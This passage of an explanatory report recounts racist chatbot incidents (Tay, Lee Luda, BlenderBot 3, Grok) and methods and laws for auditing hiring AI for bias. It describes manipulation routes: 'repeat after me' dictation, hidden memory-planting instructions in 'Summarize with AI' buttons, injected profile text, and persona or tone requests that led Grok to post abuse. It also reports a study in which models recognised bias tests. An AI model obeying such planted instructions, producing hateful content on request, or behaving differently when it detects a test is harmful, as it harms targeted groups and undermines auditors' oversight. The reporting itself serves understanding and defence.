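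Microsoft spent hours deleting posts. It first blamed a "coordinated effort by some users", as reported in AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016). On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had stress-tested Tay but had made a "critical oversight" about this kind of attack. The Washington Post pointed out that he did not explain what the company had overlooked.

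Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later the company switched it on again by mistake. The account sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, most of them telling people to take a rest. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) reports a post about smoking drugs in front of the police but no racism this time.

### Did Tay learn racism from its users?

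Many commentators thought Tay had learned its racist behaviour from its users. Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in TechRepublic's *Why Microsoft's 'Tay' AI bot went wrong* (2016) that a system designed to learn from its users "will become a reflection of their behavior". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) reports that trolls used the repeat function, but also that Tay absorbed some of their language and later produced it unprompted. The security catalogue MITRE ATLAS gives the same account, according to the copy in PromptRiskDB.

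Tay produced some offensive replies that no user had dictated. The usual example is its answer to a user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes an obscene reply about Taylor Swift that its reporter received after doing little more than doubt Tay's abilities.

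Tay's unprompted replies do not prove that it learned from its conversations, because it could have picked up the associations in them from text that Microsoft collected before launch, as pretrained language models do. In *TayAndYou*, Smerity argues that most of the replies that attracted attention were near-copies of old tweets, and that Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all. His one example, a witty reply identical to a tweet from a month earlier, shows that Tay sometimes copied old tweets, but not that it usually did.

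The evidence for repetition on command is stronger. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that a search of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets found that many of the nastiest copied what users had written. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, the security specialist Davi Ottenheimer writes that he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that users had almost always dictated the offensive ones. He says trolls cropped their screenshots to hide the command. However, he published only a small, non-random sample, so readers cannot check how often dictation was the cause.

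Thomas first wrote that dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in later conversations, but he withdrew the claim because he could find no evidence of it.

Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) also suggests that the repeat function came from ALICE, a free chatbot with hand-written rules, or a similar program, and that Microsoft had forgotten to remove the rule behind it. The post's own test only partly supports this, because the public version of ALICE echoed text after "repeat this" but answered "repeat after me" with three dots. Ottenheimer calls the analysis "scientific proof", which is much too strong for a resemblance between two programs.

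Repetition is therefore the best-documented cause of the worst posts. Live learning may have contributed, but showing this convincingly would require asking Tay the same question before and after the abuse and finding something in the later answer that users had introduced that day. Tay called feminism a cult and also said it loved feminism, but this contradiction could have come from either learning from users who disagreed with each other or copying old tweets by people who did.

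Only Microsoft had the records to answer the question. It did not disclose the type of model, the public data it had used, whether Tay updated itself during the day, or whether engineers had intended the repeat function for the public. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog claimed to have worked on Tay and called it a search engine. The claim would fit Smerity's theory, but nobody has verified it.

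### What a filter could have caught

Whichever explanation is right, Microsoft did not adequately check Tay's posts before they went out, though it had anticipated some trouble. Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity, and New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) notes that Tay had prepared answers about Eric Garner, a Black man who died after a police officer put him in a chokehold. Tay also gave several nearly identical replies condemning Gamergate. The Washington Post took these as a sign that staff had stepped in, while Thomas thought they came from a rule against trolling.

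*Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quotes the AI specialist Azeem Azhar, who suggested a list of blocked terms, a narrower range of replies, or human moderation for the first few days. Tay sent about 100 tweets a minute, so if a moderator spent five seconds on each one, Microsoft would have needed eight or nine people reading constantly. Azhar accepted that replies might have to be slower.

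A block list would have stopped the slurs but not every offensive reply. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. The same reply would be harmless if the question were about a film, so a filter has to consider the question as well as the reply.

The danger of letting bots repeat what users send them was already public knowledge. Ingram recalls that in 2015 the news company Gawker Media got a Coca-Cola bot to post passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*.

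Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, ran from 2016 to 2019. It avoided politics and religion altogether and left the conversation if a user persisted. Such a rule reduces the risk of a racist reply, but it can also shut out a user who mentions her mosque in passing.

### Lee Luda and the private messages

Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, released Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. The chatbot had the persona of a 20-year-old female student and attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*.

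Scatter Lab trained Lee Luda on chats that people had uploaded to two of its older apps, Text At and Science of Love. The apps analysed users' conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk to tell them how the other person felt about them. *South Korean AI chatbot developer fined for illegally collecting personal data* (Lee, 2021) reports the privacy regulator's finding that the company had used 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people as training material, an average of more than 15,000 each.

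Scatter Lab used the messages to train a model to judge which reply suited a conversation, and to build a database of about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written. Luda answered by choosing a sentence from this database, so a remark that someone had made privately to a boyfriend could appear unchanged in a stranger's chat.

In January 2021 users published replies from Luda that expressed disgust at lesbians and demeaned Black and disabled people. Other replies contained what looked like real names and addresses. Scatter Lab apologised and withdrew the chatbot about three weeks after its launch. Some users had asked leading questions, which could influence which sentence Luda selected. But the sentences were in the database before these users arrived, so Luda could produce them without a repeat command or live learning.

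On 28 April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, or about $92,900. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) splits the total into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million. The total was about 15 US cents for each person whose messages the company used.

All eight violations concerned personal data, not the remarks about minorities. Scatter Lab's users had agreed to "new service development", but the law firm Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회의 ‘이루다’ 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021) explains that the commission considered this too vague to count as consent. The commission also objected that the company had not pseudonymised the messages in the reply database by replacing details that could identify people. According to Verdict, the company had also collected data on 200,000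 children under 14 and uploaded some of its training data to GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

Scatter Lab brought Luda back in 2022. The company pseudonymised the training messages and used a language model to generate replies instead of reusing real people's sentences. It also added software to detect abusive messages and steer the conversation away from them.

Pseudonymising messages and composing new sentences mainly protect privacy. A hateful message is still hateful after a name is deleted, and a model trained on such messages can write similar ones. Any reduction in prejudice therefore had to come from the detection software and further training.

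### BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. The chatbot searched the internet before answering, and within days users had published replies in which it repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Readers could not tell from a screenshot whether the idea came from the training data, a search result or the user.

Meta had warned people to expect offensive answers from BlenderBot 3, and reported that users had flagged 0.11% of its responses as inappropriate. The true rate may have been higher, since people trying to provoke a racist reply have little reason to report it. Meta collected conversations and ratings to train later versions, rather than having the chatbot retrain itself as it talked, and studied ways to discount misleading feedback from trolls.

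### Learning from conversations today

Delayed training of this kind is now normal. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use some consumers' conversations to train later models, and people can refuse this in their settings. The model's weights stay fixed during conversations. Afterwards, the developer can filter the conversations, remove personal details, train a new version and test it before release. In the earlier example, the 600 abusive messages would pass through a filter before they could affect another user's replies, and the developer might notice that only 50 accounts had sent them.

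These checks can fail. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, partly using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said the ratings may have contributed to the flattery, and its tests before release had not stopped the update.

Many assistants also have a memory, a set of notes from earlier conversations that the software adds to the model's input. A new note can change replies immediately, without training. Security researchers at Microsoft found 31 companies trying to exploit this with "Summarize with AI" buttons that contained hidden instructions to remember the company as a trusted source. An instruction planted this way affects the assistant of the person who clicked, whereas a phrase absorbed through live learning could reach every user.

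## Grok: instructions, live posts and racist replies

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly on his social network X, formerly Twitter. Grok composed its worst posts itself, whereas users apparently dictated most of Tay's in 2016. xAI blamed the instructions Grok had been given.

### How a thread sets the tone

When a user tags Grok in a thread and asks a question, the model receives xAI's system prompt, the posts in the thread and sometimes search results or users' profiles. The model's weights are the same for every reply, so if Grok is polite in one thread and hateful in another, the difference comes from this input, apart from some randomness in word choice.

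A hostile thread makes a hostile reply more probable. The earlier simplified model, which mixed ordinary pages with a hate forum, illustrates how quickly this effect grows. After post-training, the forum's weight in the model was 0.01%. Suppose each hostile post in a thread multiplies the odds of "forum" by 20, and an instruction to match the thread's tone multiplies them by another 10.

| Hostile posts in the thread | Chance of an abusive next word | Same, with the instruction to match the tone |
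|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 17.8% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer could miss the danger because the instruction doesn't mention race and does almost no harm in a friendly thread.

Grok's own replies also stay in the thread, so after it posts something hateful, its next reply continues a conversation in which Grok has already made bigoted remarks.

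### "White genocide" in May 2025

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, animals or taxes. The phrase refers to an unfounded claim that the country sponsors or organises the killing of white farmers. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quotes Grok's answer to a question about a baseball pitcher's pay. Without mentioning baseball, Grok called the claim "highly debated", gave some arguments for it, and added that South African courts and officials had rejected it.

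Grok brought up white genocide even when asked about baseball, which suggested that its system prompt was the cause. A prejudice learned in training would mostly appear when someone raised the subject, whereas a system prompt comes before every question. On 15 May xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also planned to monitor Grok constantly, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

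It was the second such change in three months. In February an employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. X users spotted the problem first on both occasions.

Also in May, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" that about 6 million Jews had died in the Holocaust, because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change. That is possible, but an instruction about South Africa would not obviously affect a question about the Holocaust unless Grok was also instructed to distrust mainstream accounts.

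Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* concluded that chatbots ultimately express what their creators tell them to. The baseball reply only partly supports this. The instruction evidently made Grok raise the subject, but the reply still mentioned that the courts had rejected the claim.

### 8 July 2025

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed the published prompt. In the new version, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated.

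On 8 July an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, called children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok replied with an antisemitic catchphrase about the surname. When users asked what it meant, Grok wrote that people with names like Steinberg kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism, especially the anti-white variety", CBS News reported. One user then asked which 20th-century figure would be best at dealing with the problem, and Grok named Adolf Hitler. When asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. Grok also called itself "MechaHitler".

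Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into "recommending a second Holocaust", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI deleted many of the posts and stopped Grok from answering in text.

The company apologised a few days later with an explanation that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. According to the company, an update to related software accidentally brought back a set of old instructions at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. They were live for 16 hours, which would be until about 6 pm Eastern time on 8 July, around when the Grok account began to disown its earlier posts.

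xAI blamed three of the old lines. They are easy to confuse with the lines in the published prompt, which attracted most of the attention at the time.

| Instruction, paraphrased | Where it came from | What xAI did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that media viewpoints are biased | Published prompt | Kept it and extended it to X users |
| Make politically incorrect claims if well substantiated | Published prompt | Removed it on 8 July, then restored it with a demand for empirical evidence |
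| Don't be afraid to offend politically correct people | Old instructions | Removed it |
| Reflect the tone, context and language of the post | Old instructions | Removed it |
| Reply just like a human and be engaging | Old instructions | Removed it |

According to xAI, the old instructions made Grok prioritize engaging replies over its "core values" and reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. The company said it had deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt, which included an instruction not to engage directly with users who seemed to be manipulating or provoking Grok.

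xAI had already promised in May to publish its prompts. That did not prevent the July episode, apparently because the three lines entered through a different part of the software. A published prompt is useful to outsiders only if it includes everything the model receives.

### Competing explanations

xAI blamed the prompt and said that the underlying language model was not the cause, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The company says it identified the three lines through "ablations", which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the replies change. This is a good test, because the model and the thread stay the same while only the wording varies. The timing also supports xAI, since the worst replies fell within the 16 hours.

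However, xAI published its conclusion without the results, such as how many hateful replies disappeared when it removed each line. Even a clear result would show only that this model needed the line to produce such replies, not that the line was the only cause, because a chatbot told to match the tone of an angry thread could reply rudely without proposing camps.

xAI's explanation also cannot account for one reply that Grok posted before the update. TechCrunch reported on 6 July, a day before the update, that Grok had told a user that Jewish executives dominated Hollywood studios. The published prompt may have contributed to that reply. But its "politically incorrect" line probably did not cause the praise of Hitler by itself, because a version of the line returned within days without setting off another wave of such replies.

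Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". Leading questions and goading clearly made some of the replies worse, but they do not account for all of them. The historian Angus Johnston wrote that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok introduced the antisemitism itself. Nobody had posted anything bigoted earlier in the thread, and several users had argued against Grok without success. Engadget also reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

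A few days later Musk offered another explanation. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much garbage was coming in through the foundation model, the model produced by pretraining. This is hard to reconcile with xAI's claim that the underlying model was not at fault. Experiments support Musk's general point, since pretrained models all learn some hateful language from their training documents. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that Grok's training data included posts from X, which can be full of conspiracy theories. But xAI has disclosed little about the data, so outsiders can't tell whether Grok's was worse than that of other chatbots.

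The Decoder also argues that the affair was rooted in Musk's efforts to build his political stance into Grok. In June 2025 he had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Many of the answers were false, including a claim that Michelle Obama is a man. The next model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on subjects such as immigration. This is good evidence that xAI wanted a chatbot less inhibited about politics, and that Musk's opinions influenced its answers. It is weaker evidence about what caused the replies of 8 July, which came from the older Grok 3. It is not known whether xAI had used any of the June statements by then.

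Most of these explanations are compatible. The restored instructions may have triggered the burst of replies, and the training data may have supplied their content. "MechaHitler" may have been a character the model had already learned to imitate, like the personas researchers have brought out by fine-tuning. xAI's defence of the underlying model is the least convincing part of its account, because an instruction to be engaging contains nothing about Jews or Hitler.

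### How often Grok's replies were toxic

*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,098,394 posts from 182,707 threads involving Grok between March and early October 2025. An automatic toxicity classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. It labelled 150 of them obscene, 63 insulting, 36 sexually explicit and 117 toxic in a general sense. It did not label any as an identity attack, the category for abuse of a group.

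That zero is surprising in a dataset that covers 8 July, and there are two reasons to doubt it. xAI had deleted many of the worst posts, which is why the researchers call their toxicity rate a lower bound. The researchers had also halved their sampling in July, to about 150 conversations every six hours. At that rate, the 16 hours would have contributed only about 400 threads, or 0.2% of the total.

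The classifier was also poorly suited to finding racism in ordinary language. It checked a reply for an identity attack only if the general toxicity score was above 0.9, and the identity-attack score then had to be above 0.9 too. A calmly worded remark about Jewish surnames might never be checked. The classifier covered English and six other languages but not Polish, although Poland was among the countries that objected to Grok's July posts. The 0.09% figure therefore measures swearing and insults better than racism. Tests that put antisemitic claims to a chatbot directly, such as those by the Anti-Defamation League, avoid this problem.

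Three annotators read all 366 flagged replies and the posts that led to them. They found that toxic replies were rarely unprompted and clustered around two patterns:

- Persona adoption: a user asks Grok to speak as a character, and it follows the request at the expense of its usual restraint.
- Tone mirroring: a user writes aggressively, and Grok answers in the same style.

In an example of the first pattern, a user asked Grok to translate a post about heavy rain in Nepal, with swearing and in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg. Grok replied in a caricature of African American English, a kind of stereotyping that the classifier has no category for. In an example of the second pattern, a user swore at Grok and used a slur, and Grok answered a question about boiling meat correctly but with a lot of swearing.

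Migliarini and colleagues call this "shallow alignment", because the model treats a style as a legitimate instruction that overrides its limits on content. But when one user asked how a cartoon queen would handle "jewish subversion" in her kingdom, Grok described her protecting everyone and objected to the phrase. The annotators read only flagged replies, so the study cannot show how often a hostile thread or a requested character led to a harmless answer.

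### Incidents in 2026

In March 2026, X users started asking Grok for "vulgar" comments with nothing held back. Sky News' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* found replies that attacked Islam and Hinduism with profanity and racist abuse. Other replies blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 of the club's supporters died. Inquests concluded in 2016 that the victims were unlawfully killed.

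Like the users in the persona examples, these users asked for a style, and the replies in that style included abuse. xAI's instruction not to engage with manipulators may not help here, because someone who openly asks for a vulgar joke does not look like a manipulator. Grok did not respond to some requests, which suggests that xAI had blocked certain terms. X deleted the posts that Sky News reported to it.

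When users complained, Grok defended the Hillsborough post by arguing that football fans are not a protected group under UK hate speech law. Even if that argument is valid, it would not apply to the posts about Muslims and Hindus, because the law on stirring up hatred covers religion. An X executive, Wifredo Fernández, told MPs the next day that there had been "some unacceptable responses" and that engineers were investigating (Carroll, 2026, *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*).

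In a simpler incident in August 2026, Grok posted a false accusation against Musk and a call for his assassination after users wrote inflammatory text in their X profiles and got it to repeat the text. Grok's later explanation was a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Prompt injection means hiding an instruction in material that a model is only supposed to read. Here the users apparently asked Grok openly to repeat the text, so the incident is closer to Tay's "repeat after me" function. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is also generated text, and it cannot replace an engineer's examination of the logs.

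The reported August posts were about Musk, not race. But a profile can contain a racial slur as easily as an accusation.

### Regulators and courts

Governments reacted quickly in July 2025. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission. The main investigations since then have focused on images, after users got Grok to undress real people, including children, in photographs in late 2025 and early 2026. The European Commission opened an investigation, which was apparently still unfinished when Vergnolle discussed it on 3 December in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

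In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection, a common claim among Holocaust deniers. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France, and prosecutors there added the posts to an existing investigation of X. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026).

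Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced that investigating judges would take over the case, and asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) notes that Musk had called the original investigation "politically motivated".

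The UK government called the March posts "sickening and irresponsible" and said that the Online Safety Act covers chatbots whose users can share content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue. Ofcom was aware of the posts, but its existing investigation of X and a separate one by the privacy regulator both began after the sexualised images. Reuters' *X investigating "racist and offensive" posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) describes both investigations.

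### Meta's rules on race

xAI described Grok's July replies as a mistake. A company can also decide in advance that some racist text is acceptable. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which told staff and contractors what to accept from the company's chatbots when building and training them.

The standards banned hate speech but allowed statements that "demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics", so a chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than White people. The standards noted that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal.

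Rules like these can affect a chatbot through post-training. If a contractor has to mark such a paragraph as acceptable, the model gets no signal to avoid it. The document does not show how often Meta's chatbots wrote such paragraphs.

The rule as Reuters described it did not require any educational purpose, such as giving students an example to criticise.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said passages allowing chatbots to flirt with children were erroneous and the company had removed them. Meta did not comment on the example about race, and Stone said the company had not revised the other passages Reuters had asked about.

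## How bias is detected

Detecting bias requires testing the software, because neither a company's written rules for its chatbot nor a vendor's statement that its screening tool considers only qualifications shows what the software does. The results depend heavily on which test is used.

### Counting what happened to real applicants

An outcome audit compares the rates at which a tool selected real applicants from different groups, usually as impact ratios. The auditor needs each applicant's result and their race, sex or age. Employers' records are often incomplete because applicants can decline to give these details, and the data exchanged in the Workday case contained no ages.

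This method has the advantage of covering real people and the employer's actual cut-off. Results vary between audits. Bommasani and colleagues found racial disparities in one vendor's algorithms, whereas Kassir and colleagues, who are affiliated with the platform they studied, reported fairly small differences. Kassir's study, summarised in Webster's *Fairness Is Not Enough*, covered about 400,000 candidates assessed by 60 models at 26 employers. The impact ratios were 0.93 for Black candidates and 0.97 for Hispanic candidates, both compared with White candidates, and 0.98 for women compared with men.

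An impact ratio does not show why two rates differ. Suppose an auditor examines two tools and somehow knows which applicants can do the job.

| Tool | Group | Applicants | Qualified | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Men | 500 | 300 | 300 | |
| A | Women | 500 | 200 | 200 | 0.67 |
| B | Men | 500 | 250 | 250 | |
| B | Women | 500 | 300 | 250 | 1.00 |

Tool A fails the four-fifths rule even though it selects every qualified person and nobody else. Tool B passes over 50 qualified women and no qualified men, yet its ratio is perfect. Auditors rarely know who was qualified, and if they substitute past decisions or ratings, they may build the old bias into the test. Webster cites work by Sariola and colleagues on age discrimination, in which models that looked unbiased still had a 10-point disparity after the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data.

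### Sending matched applications

A paired-résumé audit needs no data about real applicants, but the auditor must be able to run the tool. The résumés in each pair differ in only one cue, so a consistent difference in their results shows that the cue caused it. The audit would find no bias in Tool A, but it would find bias in Tool B if that tool's results depend on the cue the auditor changes, such as a first name.

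Testing with matched applications can miss bias that works through proxies. The hypothetical model that marked down dancers was not given applicants' sex. If an auditor changed "Emily" to "Greg" on a résumé that listed dance, the score would not change, yet the employer would still be rejecting mostly women. An outcome audit would find that disparity. Matched applications are therefore better at detecting disparate treatment, and outcome audits at detecting disparate impact.

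Matched tests used to take a lot of work, because researchers wrote the résumés by hand. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, had language models write them. The researchers, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, created 100 basic candidates and added signals of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. They ranked the resulting candidates for five jobs and calculated nine measures of fairness.

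Changes in score and in who stayed on the shortlist were within the researchers' tolerance for every demographic signal, but the measures of rank changes and ranking quality both gave borderline warnings. One of these warnings was for the neutral version, which had no demographic signal, so a borderline result is not necessarily evidence of bias. An auditor who calculates nine measures should publish all nine, since a vendor could otherwise report only the most flattering ones.

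### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first place to require audits of hiring software. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, Local Law 144 bars employers from using a covered tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

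An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. This comparison can hide a disparity among top candidates. In the earlier example of cut-offs, where men averaged two points more than women, the impact ratio at the median is 0.85 if there are equal numbers of men and women, but it is 0.73 for an employer who interviews only people scoring above 60.

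The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from only 13 (3.3%). Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results had a reason not to publish.

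The other employers may not have been breaking the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's narrow definition, which Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, the tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, the most important factor, or a factor that can override other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this definition, so one that gives scores little weight can decide that it is exempt, although Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests that its recruiters may still follow the scores. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

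The New York State Comptroller then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a vendor's blog, says that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17. It adds that the city had received only two complaints and correctly routed three of the auditors' 12 test calls.

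According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often do not know that an AI tool has screened them. Two complaints in two years therefore do not show that applicants were satisfied, and a system that relies on their complaints will miss the employers that disclose nothing.

### Europe, Colorado and California

The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. Suppliers will have to manage risks, check their training data for possible bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date for this category is 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital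 Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the category includes employment. Existing European discrimination and privacy law still applies.

The amendment also makes outcome audits easier. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the amendment allows companies to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. An auditor cannot compare selection rates by ethnicity or disability without data on those characteristics.

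Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, giving lawmakers another session to reconsider it.

Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's existing employment discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. They don't require audits, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its tools for bias, how well and how recently. From 1 January 2027, separate rules from the state's privacy agency will require many businesses to tell applicants about automated hiring decisions.

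### A large test that found no clear bias

None of these laws can settle how to design a good test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) investigated whether the format of a question can reverse a model's apparent bias. Lukk's earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side.

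Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to three commercial models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5) and two with freely downloadable weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). They used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and put 40 pairs of first and last names on them. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four, with ties allowed.

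The study made 36 planned comparisons, across three fields, three formats and four groups. If names made no difference, 36 tests at the usual 0.05 threshold would still produce 1.8 false positives on average. To account for this, the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if names made no difference) from smallest to largest and compares the kth one with k × 0.05 ÷ 36. None of the 36 comparisons was statistically significant after the correction.

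Loan applicants with Black names got ratings 0.045 points higher than those with White names, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.074. Taken alone, such a gap would arise by chance only two or three times in a thousand. But the smallest of 36 p-values has to be below 0.0014 to count as significant by itself, so this gap was not significant. In hiring, the advantage for Black names was 0.047 points. The hiring callback gap was 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

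A test may also find no bias because it is not sensitive enough to detect it. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and tried to recover them.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

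The method reliably detected the two larger disparities, but the largest ranking penalty in the charity study was only 0.067 positions. The researchers therefore collected 3,000 more hiring rankings, which allowed them to rule out a penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 positions. They disclose that they decided to collect the extra rankings after seeing the first results. In lending and triage, they could not rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity study.

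Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on rankings. The difference between 0.094 and 0.049 could be due to chance, so the evidence supports saying that the two effects are comparable, but not that list order had a larger effect.

### How the models responded to being tested

When the four applications differed only in the name, the models rated them as tied every time. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not show that the models treated race differently from other details. Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models in a separate session what the request had been for, and the models described both kinds of set as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. An auditor who compares otherwise identical applications side by side may learn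 only that the model detected the match.

The researchers disguised the test by giving the four applicants different qualifications and rotating the names among them. The models then mentioned fairness or bias only 2% of the time. When the question was multiple choice, they chose "a test of fairness" 70% of the time, but they also chose it 74% of the time for sets with no demographic contrast, so listing it as an option probably suggested the answer.

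One follow-up test gave a false sign of bias. After the researchers reworded the instructions, Black names appeared to lose 0.32 points. By chance, the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect of the new wording was 0.01 points.

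### Why other audits still found gaps

Vohra and Ravikiran tested for bias based on names, using short prompts and switching off extended reasoning where possible. Their result does not exclude bias based on a dialect, a college or a description of someone's hobbies. It also does not cover prompts with the realistic company details that produced racial gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

The 12 hiring profiles may also have included few borderline applicants, the only ones for whom a name can change a yes-or-no verdict. Gao and colleagues had more chances to find such cases because they used thousands of job postings and mostly older models, but they still found no significant racial gap in GPT-5.4-mini. The null result is therefore good evidence that large name effects are not universal in recent models, but an employer still has to test its own tool with its own prompt.

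### Testing whether a screener is competent

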